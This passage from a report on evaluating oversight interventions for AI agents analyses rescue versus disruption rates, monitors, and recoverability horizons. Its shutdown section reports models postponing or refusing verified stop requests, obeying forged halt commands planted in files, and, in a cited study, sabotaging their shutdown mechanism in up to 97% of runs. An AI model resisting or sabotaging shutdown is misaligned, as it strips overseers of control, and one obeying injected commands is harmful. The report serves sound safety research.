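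Such an accurate critic can do so much harm partly because AUROC measures only how well it ranks cases, not how often it raises the alarm. In the run of 100 questions above, the critic intervened at least three times on 78 questions, although Qwen could answer 58 of the 100 alone. At least 36 of those 58 must therefore have had three or more interruptions. Raising the alarm threshold didn't solve the problem, as Qwen did worse with the critic than alone at every setting from 40% to 90%.

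The agents also made poor use of the help. In one test, Qwen succeeded in 57% of runs with no interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted at random about as often. Even a critic that interrupted only the runs that were going to fail would have raised the three agents' scores on HotPotQA by just 4 to 8 points, because with no disruptions the formula reduces to p × r, and r was low.

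*Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) reports a similar result for a different monitor, whose developers moved the warnings to other points in the run while keeping their number the same. Warning at the right time improved success by only 0.88 points (95% confidence interval −4.39 to 6.14), though the interval is wide enough that good timing might still matter. The benefit the developers could detect came from the information on how to recover that the agent received with the warning.

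Many errors also need no outside help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them on their own, often within a few steps. The share was 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on a separate set of web tasks. A monitor that intervenes at every error will interrupt many agents that are already recovering. Duan and colleagues therefore suggest predicting which errors the agent won't fix. That prediction is more useful to an operator than knowing only that an error has occurred, but it doesn't show whether intervening would fix the error.

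An alternative is to let the agent finish the task twice and keep the better result, though this is unsuitable for actions with lasting effects, such as payments. Always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points on HotPotQA. But when Vasudev and colleagues used their critic to choose between a right and a wrong run, it picked correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and only 2 of 8 for Qwen.

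### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues propose a small pilot before deploying any intervention. The operator runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention, estimates p, r and d, and deploys it only if p is well above the threshold.

Their own pilot, on ALFWorld, is the one mentioned earlier, in which Qwen failed 89% of the time and intervening rescued 12% of the failing runs. It also spoiled 56% of the successful ones. The threshold is therefore

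0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%

Intervention should help here, because 89% of runs would fail without it, which is above the break-even rate of 82%. The disruption rate (56%) is nearly five times the rescue rate (12%), but only about 11% of runs would have succeeded and so could be spoiled. The expected gain in the success rate is 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or about 4.7 percentage points.

Rollback added 4.7 points in the pilot, but this isn't evidence for the formula, which only rearranges the pilot's own counts. Testing the formula means checking whether the pilot's rates predict results on other tasks. Across all 202 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 94% of the time. At that failure rate, the pilot's rates imply a gain of about 8 points, but rollback added only one or two.

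The best result on the full set was a gain of 2.8 points from appending a warning (p = 0.014). But the researchers tested four variants, trying each intervention with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. Multiplying the p-value by four to allow for this gives 0.056, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as an indication of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate. The evidence for the losses on HotPotQA is much stronger.

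The pilot is also too small to measure the disruption rate precisely. The reported percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three for each task, of which 16 succeeded without intervention, and interventions spoiled nine of those. Nine out of 16 is compatible with a true disruption rate anywhere from 30% to 80%, which would put the threshold between 71% and 87%. The threshold's range should be wider still, because this calculation ignores the uncertainty in the rescue rate and treats repeats of the same task as independent. An evaluator needs enough successes to measure disruption and enough failures to measure rescue, which is difficult with an agent that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

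### Collisions that a safety system causes

Aviation engineers have for decades counted both the near-collisions that a safety system fails to prevent and those it causes. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Drumm (1996) evaluated TCAS by comparing each simulated encounter with the same encounter without TCAS, called the "planned encounter". A near-collision that occurs both with and without TCAS is "unresolved", and one that occurs only with TCAS is "induced".

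Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, simulated 500,000 encounters based on American radar data. They counted a near-collision when two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Their results for two aircraft with TCAS work out as follows:

| Per million encounters | Both crews follow TCAS | One crew ignores it |
|---|---|---|
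| Near-collisions without TCAS | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Unresolved | 40 | 166 |
| Induced | 10 | 132 |

If both crews follow the advice, the paired rescue rate is 98.7% and the disruption rate is about 1 in 100,000. The threshold above which TCAS prevents more near-collisions than it causes is then also about 1 in 100,000. Without TCAS, about 1 in 320 encounters would end in a near-collision, so it prevents far more than it causes, even though most encounters are harmless. A rescue mechanism can be worth having even when failures are rare, provided that it almost never spoils a safe run.

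Regulators calculate a risk ratio by adding the two kinds of near-collision and dividing the total by the number expected without TCAS. When both crews comply, the ratio is 50 ÷ 3,100, or 1.6%. According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), the International Civil Aviation Organization requires a ratio of at most 4% when the other aircraft has a collision-avoidance system and 18% when it doesn't. A system that prevents collisions can still exceed these limits if it causes too many new ones. Unlike the disruption rate, the risk ratio doesn't change when harmless encounters are added to the simulation.

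The good figures depend on how pilots respond. When one crew ignores the advice, induced near-collisions become about 14 times as common and make up 44% of the near-collisions that remain. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports that only 13% of pilots near Boston who were instructed to climb reacted as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 24% moved in the wrong direction, in some cases probably because they could see the other aircraft. In simulations of a remotely controlled military drone, the risk rose sharply if the response took longer than 10 to 15 seconds, and with a long enough delay TCAS could create more risk than it removed.

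Real accidents are difficult to classify in this way. In 2002, two aircraft equipped with the collision-avoidance system TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller had told the Russian crew to descend when they received a TCAS instruction to climb. The other crew received a TCAS instruction to descend, and both aircraft descended. Without TCAS, the other crew's aircraft might have stayed level and the two might have missed each other, but there is no way to test this.

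A safety system can miss fewer rescues without making more needless interventions. In its *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020), the International Civil Aviation Organization reports that in simulations a newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa, led to about 20% fewer near-collisions than TCAS and gave fewer unnecessary alerts.

### When a missed rescue costs more than a spoiled run

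The formula so far gives equal weight to a rescued run and a spoiled run. That is fair for quiz questions and near-collisions, but a supporter of intervention could reply that it is absurd for catastrophes. Stopping an agent that is about to wipe a hospital's records is worth interrupting many other tasks.

The formula can take this into account. Suppose a failure costs k times as much as a spoiled run. Intervention then pays when k × p × r is greater than (1 − p) × d, which gives

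p > d ÷ (k × r + d)

With the pilot's 12% rescue rate and 56% disruption rate, the threshold falls quickly:

| Cost of a failure compared with a spoiled run | Intervention pays if the failure rate is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 82% |
| 10 times | 32% |
| 100 times | 4.5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.5% |

The reply is therefore right that, in principle, even this clumsy intervention is worth having if the failures are harmful enough. But if 1% of 10,000 runs would end in catastrophe, the intervention would prevent 12 catastrophes and spoil 5,544 good runs, or 462 for every rescue, and people would soon want to switch it off. Kuchar and Drumm warn that false alarms can lead pilots to distrust a system and ignore it. If operators ignored half of the interventions at random, the threshold would stay the same, but six of the 12 catastrophes would no longer be prevented.

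The reply also assumes that a spoiled run does little harm. In aviation, a collision caused by an intervention kills as many people as one the intervention failed to prevent. An emergency stop on a motorway can also cause the crash it was meant to prevent. Engineers can reduce this harm, and halving it lowers the threshold exactly as much as halving the disruption rate. Pausing an agent and asking a person may therefore be better than undoing its work, if a pause is safe. The evaluator should also fix k before seeing the results, since a company could justify almost any intervention by choosing a large enough value afterwards.

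A small pilot is little help when catastrophes are rare. If 50 runs pass without a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate is probably below 6% by the rule of three, but the break-even rate, above which the intervention does more good than harm, could be 0.5% or lower. An evaluator can still measure the rescue rate by planting failures in a simulation, and the disruption rate by running the mechanism on ordinary tasks. The catastrophe rate has to come from other evidence, and if nobody can estimate it, the evaluator can at least report the break-even rate.

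## Comparing responses from the same moment of failure

With a simulated AI system, an evaluator can save the state of a failing run, restore it many times and try different responses, which a surgeon can't do with a patient. Every response then faces the same failure, so differences in case mix don't affect the comparison. Repeating each response from the same saved state also shows how much of the result is due to luck.

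### How to restart a failing run

The method has five steps:

1. Run the system normally and save its complete state at regular intervals.
2. Restore a saved state, change nothing, and check that the run repeats itself.
3. Restore the state again and apply one response, such as leaving the system alone, handing over control or stopping.
4. Let the run continue, with only the time the original run had left, and record how it ends.
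5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times for each response, and then at other saved moments.

The saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next, and all of it has to come from the same moment. If an agent's files came from step 20 and its memory from step 25, the agent would look for edits that no longer existed. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for software agents, avoids this by saving the agent's entire disk after every turn, together with the matching record of its work. It also bans programs that keep running in the background, so nothing important is missing from the disk. *RippleCP* (2026) saves the working files and the agent's transcript, but not open sessions or programs that are still running, so an agent that was halfway through using a live database might behave differently after a restart.

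The check in step 2 is meant to catch such differences. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated robot runs from saved states 3,000 times, and the robot's joints followed the original path exactly every time. But a stricter test, with the added random noise switched off, showed that the restored robot's observations didn't match the original run on tasks with simulated sensor noise. The researchers fixed the fault and reran the affected cases.

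Software agents can be harder to replay. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* re-executed every recorded command and compared the output with the original, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. It could rebuild only 70 of 94 runs, because the others printed values that changed each time. Dropping the other 24 keeps the comparison accurate, but the remaining sample may contain too few failures that involve timing or chance.

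The responses should also start with the same information. *AgentRewind* (2026) tested whether agents benefit from being able to return to an earlier step. Both versions of the agent started from identical copies of a failed state and received the same record of the failure. Otherwise, the version that could go back might have done better only because it knew more about what had gone wrong.

Researchers have to test responses to a failure because even an expert can't reliably tell which would work just by looking at the failure. In *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026), an AI model diagnosed failed robot runs and suggested fixes, using information about the task that the robot couldn't see. When the researchers restored the runs and tried its 3,114 suggestions, only about 55% improved the outcome. Robots trained on the fixes that had worked recovered from 26% of test failures,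 compared with 5% for robots trained on unchecked suggestions.

### Several responses to one failure

Some robots plan a batch of movements and carry them out without looking again, so the arm can continue its planned movements after an object has slipped from the gripper. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared seven responses to such problems in a simulated kitchen. They restored each run to the moment of the monitor's first alarm and gave every response the same random numbers, so that luck was less likely to favour one of them.

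Waiting for the current batch to finish rescued 7.4% of the failing runs. Replacing every movement that could still be changed rescued 13.2%, but spoiled 6.8% of the runs that would have succeeded. The best response, which kept more of the old plan when the problem looked small, rescued 16.9% and spoiled 2.8%. By the formula from the previous section, this response has a net benefit if more than 14% of the runs would otherwise fail, compared with 34% for replacing everything.

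Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, varied how much help an agent received after an error. They saved 129 states in which an agent had just made a mistake, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. Twelve models then took over from these states, though two of them attempted only 75. On telephone and banking tasks, the models together made 455 attempts at each level of help:

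| Help given | Errors corrected, out of 455 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 11 |
| The action that was wrong | 14 |
| A repair plan | 54 |

An alarm alone was almost useless here, and so was pointing to the mistake. Even the plan didn't help much. Across these tasks and a second set, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, fully recovered in 16% of attempts without help and 27% with a plan. On the telephone and banking tasks, a full recovery meant correcting the error, finishing the task and telling the user about the mistake.

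Some of these errors were impossible to fix. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a working fix for 57 errors and proved from the environment's code that another 15 had none. They couldn't determine whether the remaining 57 were fixable. No model corrected any of the 15. A failure-to-rescue rate would count these 15 as failures of the rescue mechanism, although only preventing the errors could have helped.

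### The recoverability horizon

Repeating the comparison throughout a run shows how long a rescue remains possible. The recoverability horizon is the latest saved moment at which at least one available response has a stated chance of success, such as 50%:

horizon = latest t at which the highest P(success in the time left | state at t, response) ≥ 50%

"Highest" means the highest among the available responses. If no moment in the run meets the condition, the run has no horizon.

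Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured horizons for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot arm movements. They recorded 1,562 simulated runs, of which 262 failed, and restarted the simulation 128,340 times from 10,083 saved moments. Each run was limited to 220 steps, and a restart had only the steps that remained.

The researchers compared letting the model continue with running a fixed script. In the script, the arm froze, in some cases moved down and opened its gripper, and then backed away before the model resumed control. The script took 20 or 30 steps. Small random disturbances to the arm made the restarts differ.

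The researchers restarted from each moment four times per response at first, and up to 16 times if the success rate was close to the 50% threshold. To avoid being misled by a few lucky restarts, they used a cautious estimate of the success rate, under which a moment qualified with three successes out of four or ten out of 16.

In this table, a failure is recoverable if at least one saved moment qualified:

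| Setting | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, varied tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, varied tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate disturbance | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strong disturbance | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first setting, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable when either response was allowed, compared with 14 when only continuing was allowed. For the 13 failures that were recoverable both ways, the script also gave rescuers more time, moving the horizon later by a median of 40 steps.

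The same script made things worse when the researchers had weakened OpenVLA-OFT by disturbing its movements during the original runs. Many of those failures may have been bad luck that the model could overcome if left alone, in which case the script only used up time. With π0.5, the script didn't change the number of recoverable failures, but it moved the median horizon from step 90 to step 70. An evaluator who calls a failure recoverable therefore needs to say which responses were available.

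Some of the 34 recoverable failures could still go unrescued, because somebody has to respond at a suitable moment, and even then the response may work only half the time. In the other 32 failures, neither response was reliable enough at any moment. A faster monitor would help little with those, and the engineers would need a better response or a way to prevent the failure.

A typical failure has 28 saved moments, so one might pass by chance. To check, the researchers restarted 20 of the failures 32 times from every saved moment for each response. All 20 kept their original classification as recoverable or not. The horizon moved in three of them when the response was continuing and in one when it was the script.

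The horizon can pass before anything looks wrong. When continuing was the only response, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the robot dropped an object, in the runs where that happened. For every monitor tested, more than half of the alarms came after this horizon. But in the OpenVLA-OFT settings, about 73% of alarms raised at random times would also have been late, so the monitors' lateness partly reflects how early the horizon came.

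The horizon is the last moment when the script has a good chance of success, but its chance may be poor at some earlier moments. In eight of the 20 failures that the researchers re-examined, the chance fell and later rose again.

Some errors become impossible to fix as soon as they are made. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 runs one state at a time. In nine, they could identify exactly when the error became impossible to fix, and each time it was at the mistaken action itself. In 14 others, the error was still fixable at the end of the run.

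Reading a failed run's log is a poor substitute for measuring where the chance of success fell. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* measured a software agent's chance of success throughout 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 restarts per run. It also had four AI models mark the first mistake in each run. The agent's chance of success didn't fall at all at about two-thirds of the marked steps that were tested. Restarting the task from the moment chosen using the measurements raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting from the step a model marked lowered it by three to eight percentage points.

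### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

Even a response that works may not be worth triggering if the monitor gives too many false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the break-even false-alarm rate for the simple response of stopping the robot, resetting the scene and trying again. This rate is the share of successful runs that a monitor can interrupt before using it becomes worse than never intervening.

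They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the time it had left. A false alarm causes a reset that nobody needed. The break-even rate is

(p × a × s) ÷ ((1 − p) × L)

Here p is the share of runs that fail, a is the share of failures that set off the alarm, s is the saving from stopping a failure early, and L is the loss from a false alarm.

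One monitor raised the alarm when the arm had barely moved for a while. With OpenVLA-OFT on the varied tasks, the inputs were:

- p = 13.7%;
- a = 87.9%;
- s = 0.09, because the alarm sounded at step 133 on average, 87 steps before the time limit;
- L = 1.24, made up of 1 for the reset and 0.30 for completing the task afresh, minus 0.06 for cutting the interrupted run short.

One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 detected failures. In 1,000 runs, about 137 fail and the monitor detects 121 of them, which saves the equivalent of 10.8 resets. Nine false alarms among the 863 successful runs, a rate of about 1%, would more than cancel that saving. The researchers had tuned the monitor to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but on new runs the rate was 7.25%. At that rate, 1,000 runs would produce about 63 false alarms, which would add the equivalent of 78 resets.

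With π0.5, the monitor would break even at a rate of 0.45%, but its actual rate was 7.04%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at only 2.0% to 3.3% across the two models. None of the four types of monitor showed a saving over never intervening on these tasks. One did save money in three of six tests with the weakened robot, which failed more often.

When an alarm triggered the recovery script, a gentler response than a reset, the extra losses fell by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. Losses still weren't clearly lower than with no intervention.

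These results depend on values that the researchers chose. They valued a successful run at between 0.05 and 0.5 resets, and the monitor in the example was a net loss throughout that range. However, they didn't count the damage a failing robot could do if it kept running after the alarm. By the same formula, the monitor would break even if each early stop also prevented damage worth about 0.6 resets. That isn't much if a reset means putting a block back on a table and a failure means a broken arm. The 1% figure shouldn't be applied to robots that can hurt people.

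### When the same risk calls for opposite responses

Many oversight systems intervene when an agent's estimated chance of failure passes a threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that this estimate isn't enough to decide what to do. Two agents may both be 80% likely to fail, but an expert could rescue one of them while the other has already made its task impossible. It makes sense to hand the first task to the expert and abandon the second.

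They tested this on ALFWorld, the simulated household used in the research on interruptions. From each saved state, they tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert planner built into the simulator, and giving up. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and giving up was best in 48%. The two kinds of state were mixed all along the risk scale, so no risk threshold could separate them.

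Making the risk estimates more accurate doesn't solve this. In one test, researchers corrected an agent's stated confidence, reducing its average error as a probability from 0.463 to 0.006. The controller's decisions didn't improve, because the correction left the ranking of the states unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of decisions by regret, which is the score of the best response minus the score of the one the controller chose, averaged over the test states. Success earned 1 point, failure lost 1 and giving up scored 0. Each step deducted 0.01 and a handover deducted 0.05. Suppose an expert would finish a task in ten steps, for a score of 0.85, while the agent would fail after 15 steps, for −1.15. A controller that gives up has a regret of 0.85, and one that lets the agent continue has a regret of 2.

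The researchers then trained two controllers with the same information and design. One learned to predict whether the agent would fail, and the other to predict the score from handing over. Average regret was 0.51 for the first and 0.09 for the second. In a further test, with states spread throughout each run, the figures were 0.30 and 0.10.

That comparison used an expert that was very good at the tasks. When the researchers made the expert stop after two or three steps, the controller that predicted only the score from handing over did worse on average than the one that predicted failure. A controller that predicted the scores from both continuing and handing over still did better than both of them. This makes sense because the decision to hand over depends on the difference between those two scores.

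Zhang and colleagues also ran controllers on 300 new household tasks, with the stronger model GPT-5.4 taking over instead of the built-in expert:

| Rule | Handed over | Succeeded | Failed | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Hand over or give up according to failure risk | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Choose according to the predicted results of each response | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% |

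The controller trained on the results of interventions succeeded on 23 more tasks than the one based on failure risk, with 39 fewer handovers. The two controllers also differed in design, so the training may explain only part of the gain. Under the researchers' scoring, the better controller averaged 0.02 points per task, while giving up immediately would have scored −0.01. These scores are close because the scoring penalizes a failure as much as it rewards a success, and an operator who minded failures less would value the extra successes more.

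The advantage also depended on having a useful intervention. In a simulated science laboratory, where a handover supplied three correct steps, the improvement in regret was 0.08. On school mathematics problems, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its own answer, it was 0.03. On questions that required combining several facts, the researchers couldn't distinguish the improvement from zero.

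Collecting the training data roughly doubled the compute needed to run the agent from each saved state. In a separate test with four possible responses, using only a quarter of the extra restarts kept 92% of the benefit. The finished controller makes each decision in about a millisecond and needs no restarts, so an operator could use it on systems that can't be restored to a saved state, if they resemble the simulation.

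### Failures that nobody can replay

All 262 failures in *RESCUE* were timeouts, in which the robot ran out of steps, and none ended with a collision or an injury. Timeouts are unusually easy to recover from because the robot can keep trying until the last step and may only need more time. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues gave π0.5 a fresh allowance of steps after each restart, its horizon moved later by a median of 30 steps. More time wouldn't help after an irreversible failure, such as knocking a glass off the table.

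Timeouts also make monitors look better than they are. Every failure lasted 220 steps, so a monitor could separate failures from successes perfectly just by counting steps. The monitor in the false-alarm example had an AUROC of 0.98 on whole runs, but only 0.64 on the early part of the runs.

A rescue that works in simulation may fail on a real machine, where parts wear out, objects slide unpredictably and commands arrive late. Bernat and colleagues tried their trained controller on a physical robot arm, and it succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, compared with 12 and 11 for two alternatives. This suggests the training partly carried over, but 30 trials are too few to show that the controller is better than the alternatives. The researchers needed the simulator to check the fixes because resetting a physical scene to the same state can be expensive or impossible.

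Software agents that deal with the outside world have a similar problem. An evaluator can restore an agent's files, but can't unsend its emails or make a customer forget a conversation. Simulating the customer, as Dokme and colleagues did, makes restarts possible, but a real customer might react differently to an agent that admits a mistake.

A human rescuer can't be reset either. An operator who has seen a failure once will recognise it the second time, so an evaluator needs a different person for each response, and part of any difference in results will come from differences between the people. With enough failures, the evaluator can assign operators and responses at random as each failure occurs. This shows which response works better on average, but not which would have saved a particular run. Random assignment is acceptable only when nobody yet knows that one response is more dangerous.

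## Shutdown on command and in recorded incidents

When something goes wrong, an operator can shut the system down in two ways, which need different tests. A requested stop is a message telling the agent to stop, and it works only if the agent complies. An imposed stop takes away something the agent needs, such as electricity, network access, or the passwords and digital keys that let it use other services.

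### Requested and imposed stops

An AI agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a program that turns the text into actions. Perez points out that a model's refusal to stop has no effect unless the program acts on it. The program is ordinary software, so an operator can revoke its credentials or cut its connection whatever the model writes.

Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent, from the model down to the power supply. Different companies often control them, and a halt at one can leave something running at another. For example, shutting down the program leaves the model available to its other users. Cutting the power can destroy the logs investigators need.

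A test of a requested stop has to check that the agent stops when an authorised person asks and carries on when anyone else does. It also has to check that the agent's processes end after it agrees to stop.

A test of an imposed stop shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The evaluator should cut off access in the middle of a task, preferably one that is going wrong, and then check every server and account the agent was using. The evaluator should report how long the stop took, which actions still went through afterwards and whether the system stayed in a safe state. An imposed stop is a standby device like a shutdown valve, so the probability of failure on demand is a suitable measure.

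An agent that cooperates with a request to stop can finish writing a file first, while a sudden cut-off may leave a database half changed. An operator could ask first and cut off access if the agent hasn't stopped within a few seconds. If requests fail 10% of the time and the cut-off fails 1% of the time, both will fail in 0.1% of cases, unless a common cause such as a network fault blocks both.

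### 63,000 requests to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured how seven models respond to requested stops. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at ten randomly chosen points, added a request to stop and recorded the model's reply. The recordings came from three datasets:

- SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software;
- Terminal-Bench 2, in which they carry out tasks by typing commands;
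- SWE-chat, which contains real sessions between developers and coding agents.

The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each dataset and six versions of the request. One simply told the agent to stop. The others announced an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production outage, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget. They tested every combination of seven models, 150 tasks, six requests and ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests.

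A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature to see whether it came from the authorised operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. The overall rates were 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, but the models differed widely:

| Model | Non-compliance, SWE-bench | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench | Non-compliance, SWE-chat | No registered stop, Terminal-Bench |
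|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% |

The last column is higher because non-compliance leaves out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or badly formatted ones. Models did not register a stop in 3.2% of tests on SWE-bench, 9.7% on Terminal-Bench and 3.3% on SWE-chat, two to four times the non-compliance rates.

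Someone calculating a failure-to-rescue rate should start from these higher figures, because an operator in an emergency needs the agent to stop, and an unreadable reply doesn't show that it has. The figures may be too pessimistic, though, since an agent that sends an empty reply isn't doing any work in that reply, and some programs might shut it down at that point.

Non-compliance varied widely with the wording of the request. Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of the production-outage requests on Terminal-Bench but only 2.3% of the task cancellations. On SWE-chat, its highest failure rate was 18.2%, for the plain request to stop. The effect of timing was inconsistent. Non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, while Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. A company that tests only one request at one moment could easily miss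 its model's worst case.

Even 63,000 tests provide less certainty than that many independent tests would. Fable 5 complied or gave no clear answer in all 3,000 of its Terminal-Bench tests. If those tests were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its non-compliance rate at 0.1%. But they came from only 50 tasks, and if each task always produced the same result, the limit would be about 6%. The right limit lies somewhere in between.

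Another AI model sorted the explanations that agents gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 39% of the non-compliant replies and put the task first in 22%. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in about half of the non-compliant replies. Some agents read the budget warning as a reason to work faster. On SWE-chat, agents accepted the order to stop in 18.5% of the non-compliant replies but used the command for postponing. Better instructions might fix this.

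### Checking who sent the request

Biyani and colleagues first ran a smaller test without the signature check, using 300 requests per model on each of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Non-compliance was much higher than with it. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate was 47.5% without the check and 11.7% with it, while Fable 5's was 23% without it and zero with it.

These comparisons overstate the check's benefit, because the smaller test counted every reply without a registered stop as non-compliance and the main test did not. When both tests are scored by registered stops, the share of requests across the seven models that produced no stop fell from 17.3% to 9.7% on Terminal-Bench and from 6.6% to 3.2% on SWE-bench. The check therefore roughly halved the failures, whereas the published rates suggest a cut of 80% to 90%. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek failed to stop more often with the check (28.5% of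 the time) than without it (6.7%), possibly because the longer instructions made it easier to send an invalid reply.

Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after a successful check. That sounds alarming, but most agents on SWE-chat checked the signature, so most replies of any kind came after a check. These are the rates that matter more:

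| | Non-compliance after a successful check | Non-compliance without one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| SWE-chat | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Agents that checked who sent the request were more likely to comply, but checking may not have caused this, because the agents chose whether to check. A valid signature confirms the sender but doesn't ensure that an agent will put stopping ahead of finishing its task. Qwen still failed to comply with 5.4% of the SWE-chat requests it had verified. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not submitted it.

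Agents can also stop when they shouldn't, and an outsider could exploit this by faking a stop request to disrupt good work. The researchers placed the overseer's emergency halt command in files and query results that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, where they should have ignored it. Without a signature check, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok in 15, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12, Kimi and DeepSeek in five each, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none.

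Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check a request can avoid obeying false requests only by resisting genuine ones. Gemini, which obeyed almost every request, and Qwen, which resisted many, fit that conclusion. But it comes from comparing false requests in one wording with genuine requests in six. When the genuine requests used the same overseer's wording as the false ones, Kimi and DeepSeek each obeyed all 50 and Fable 5 obeyed 48. Fable 5 therefore handled both kinds well without any signature, perhaps because it could tell an instruction from text in a file. With only 50 genuine and 32 false requests per model, this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

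The researchers didn't repeat the false requests with the signature check available, so nobody knows how much protection it would give. The check can protect only agents that use it. GPT-5.6 Sol verified 7% of the Terminal-Bench requests and stopped for 99.7% of them, so it would probably stop for many forgeries too. Perez recommends that both the authentication and the means of stopping work independently of the agent. Software outside the agent could verify the signature and then cut off access, so that the stop is imposed rather than requested.

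### What the shutdown tests leave out

The agents in these tests were doing ordinary work when the request arrived, so there was no failure to detect and no operator who had to decide what to do. The researchers also blocked the agents' task commands, and they note that a reply agreeing to stop doesn't establish that a running process would have shut down for good. The tests cover only the beginning of the action stage, one of the four stages of a rescue.

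An agent that is deleting the wrong files because it misread an instruction may well obey a request to stop as readily as one doing useful work, but an agent pursuing a harmful goal it picked up in training might not. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in the task. They also didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent its operators from asking it to stop.

The results depend heavily on the set-up. Perez describes an earlier study by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models in which the agents could access the shutdown mechanism. Some models sabotaged it in up to 97% of runs. A low non-compliance rate in *ShutdownMod* is therefore little reassurance about a system that gives an agent access to its own shutdown mechanism.

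Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models rated how much the recordings looked like evaluations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for a separate set of real conversations. SWE-chat is therefore probably the best guide to everyday use, although its scoring rules also differed from those of the other two datasets. The ratings measure only how the recordings looked to the two models, not whether the agents suspected a test.

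### What stopped AI systems in real incidents

Perez looked for stops in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near-harm involving AI. The study coded 1,400 incidents and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. The remaining 1,213 divide as follows:

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| No stop, although one was available | 340 |
| No stop, because nobody had the legal authority to require one | 506 |
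| No stop, because the necessary technology was missing | 126 |
| A company or other private body withdrew the system | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop worked | 32 |

There was no stop of any kind in 972 incidents (80%). Where a stop was available, somebody used it in 241 of 581 incidents (about 41%).

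Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded every incident using the database's summary and up to eight reports for each. Perez had set the questions beforehand and settled disagreements between the models by personal judgment or by rules chosen in advance.

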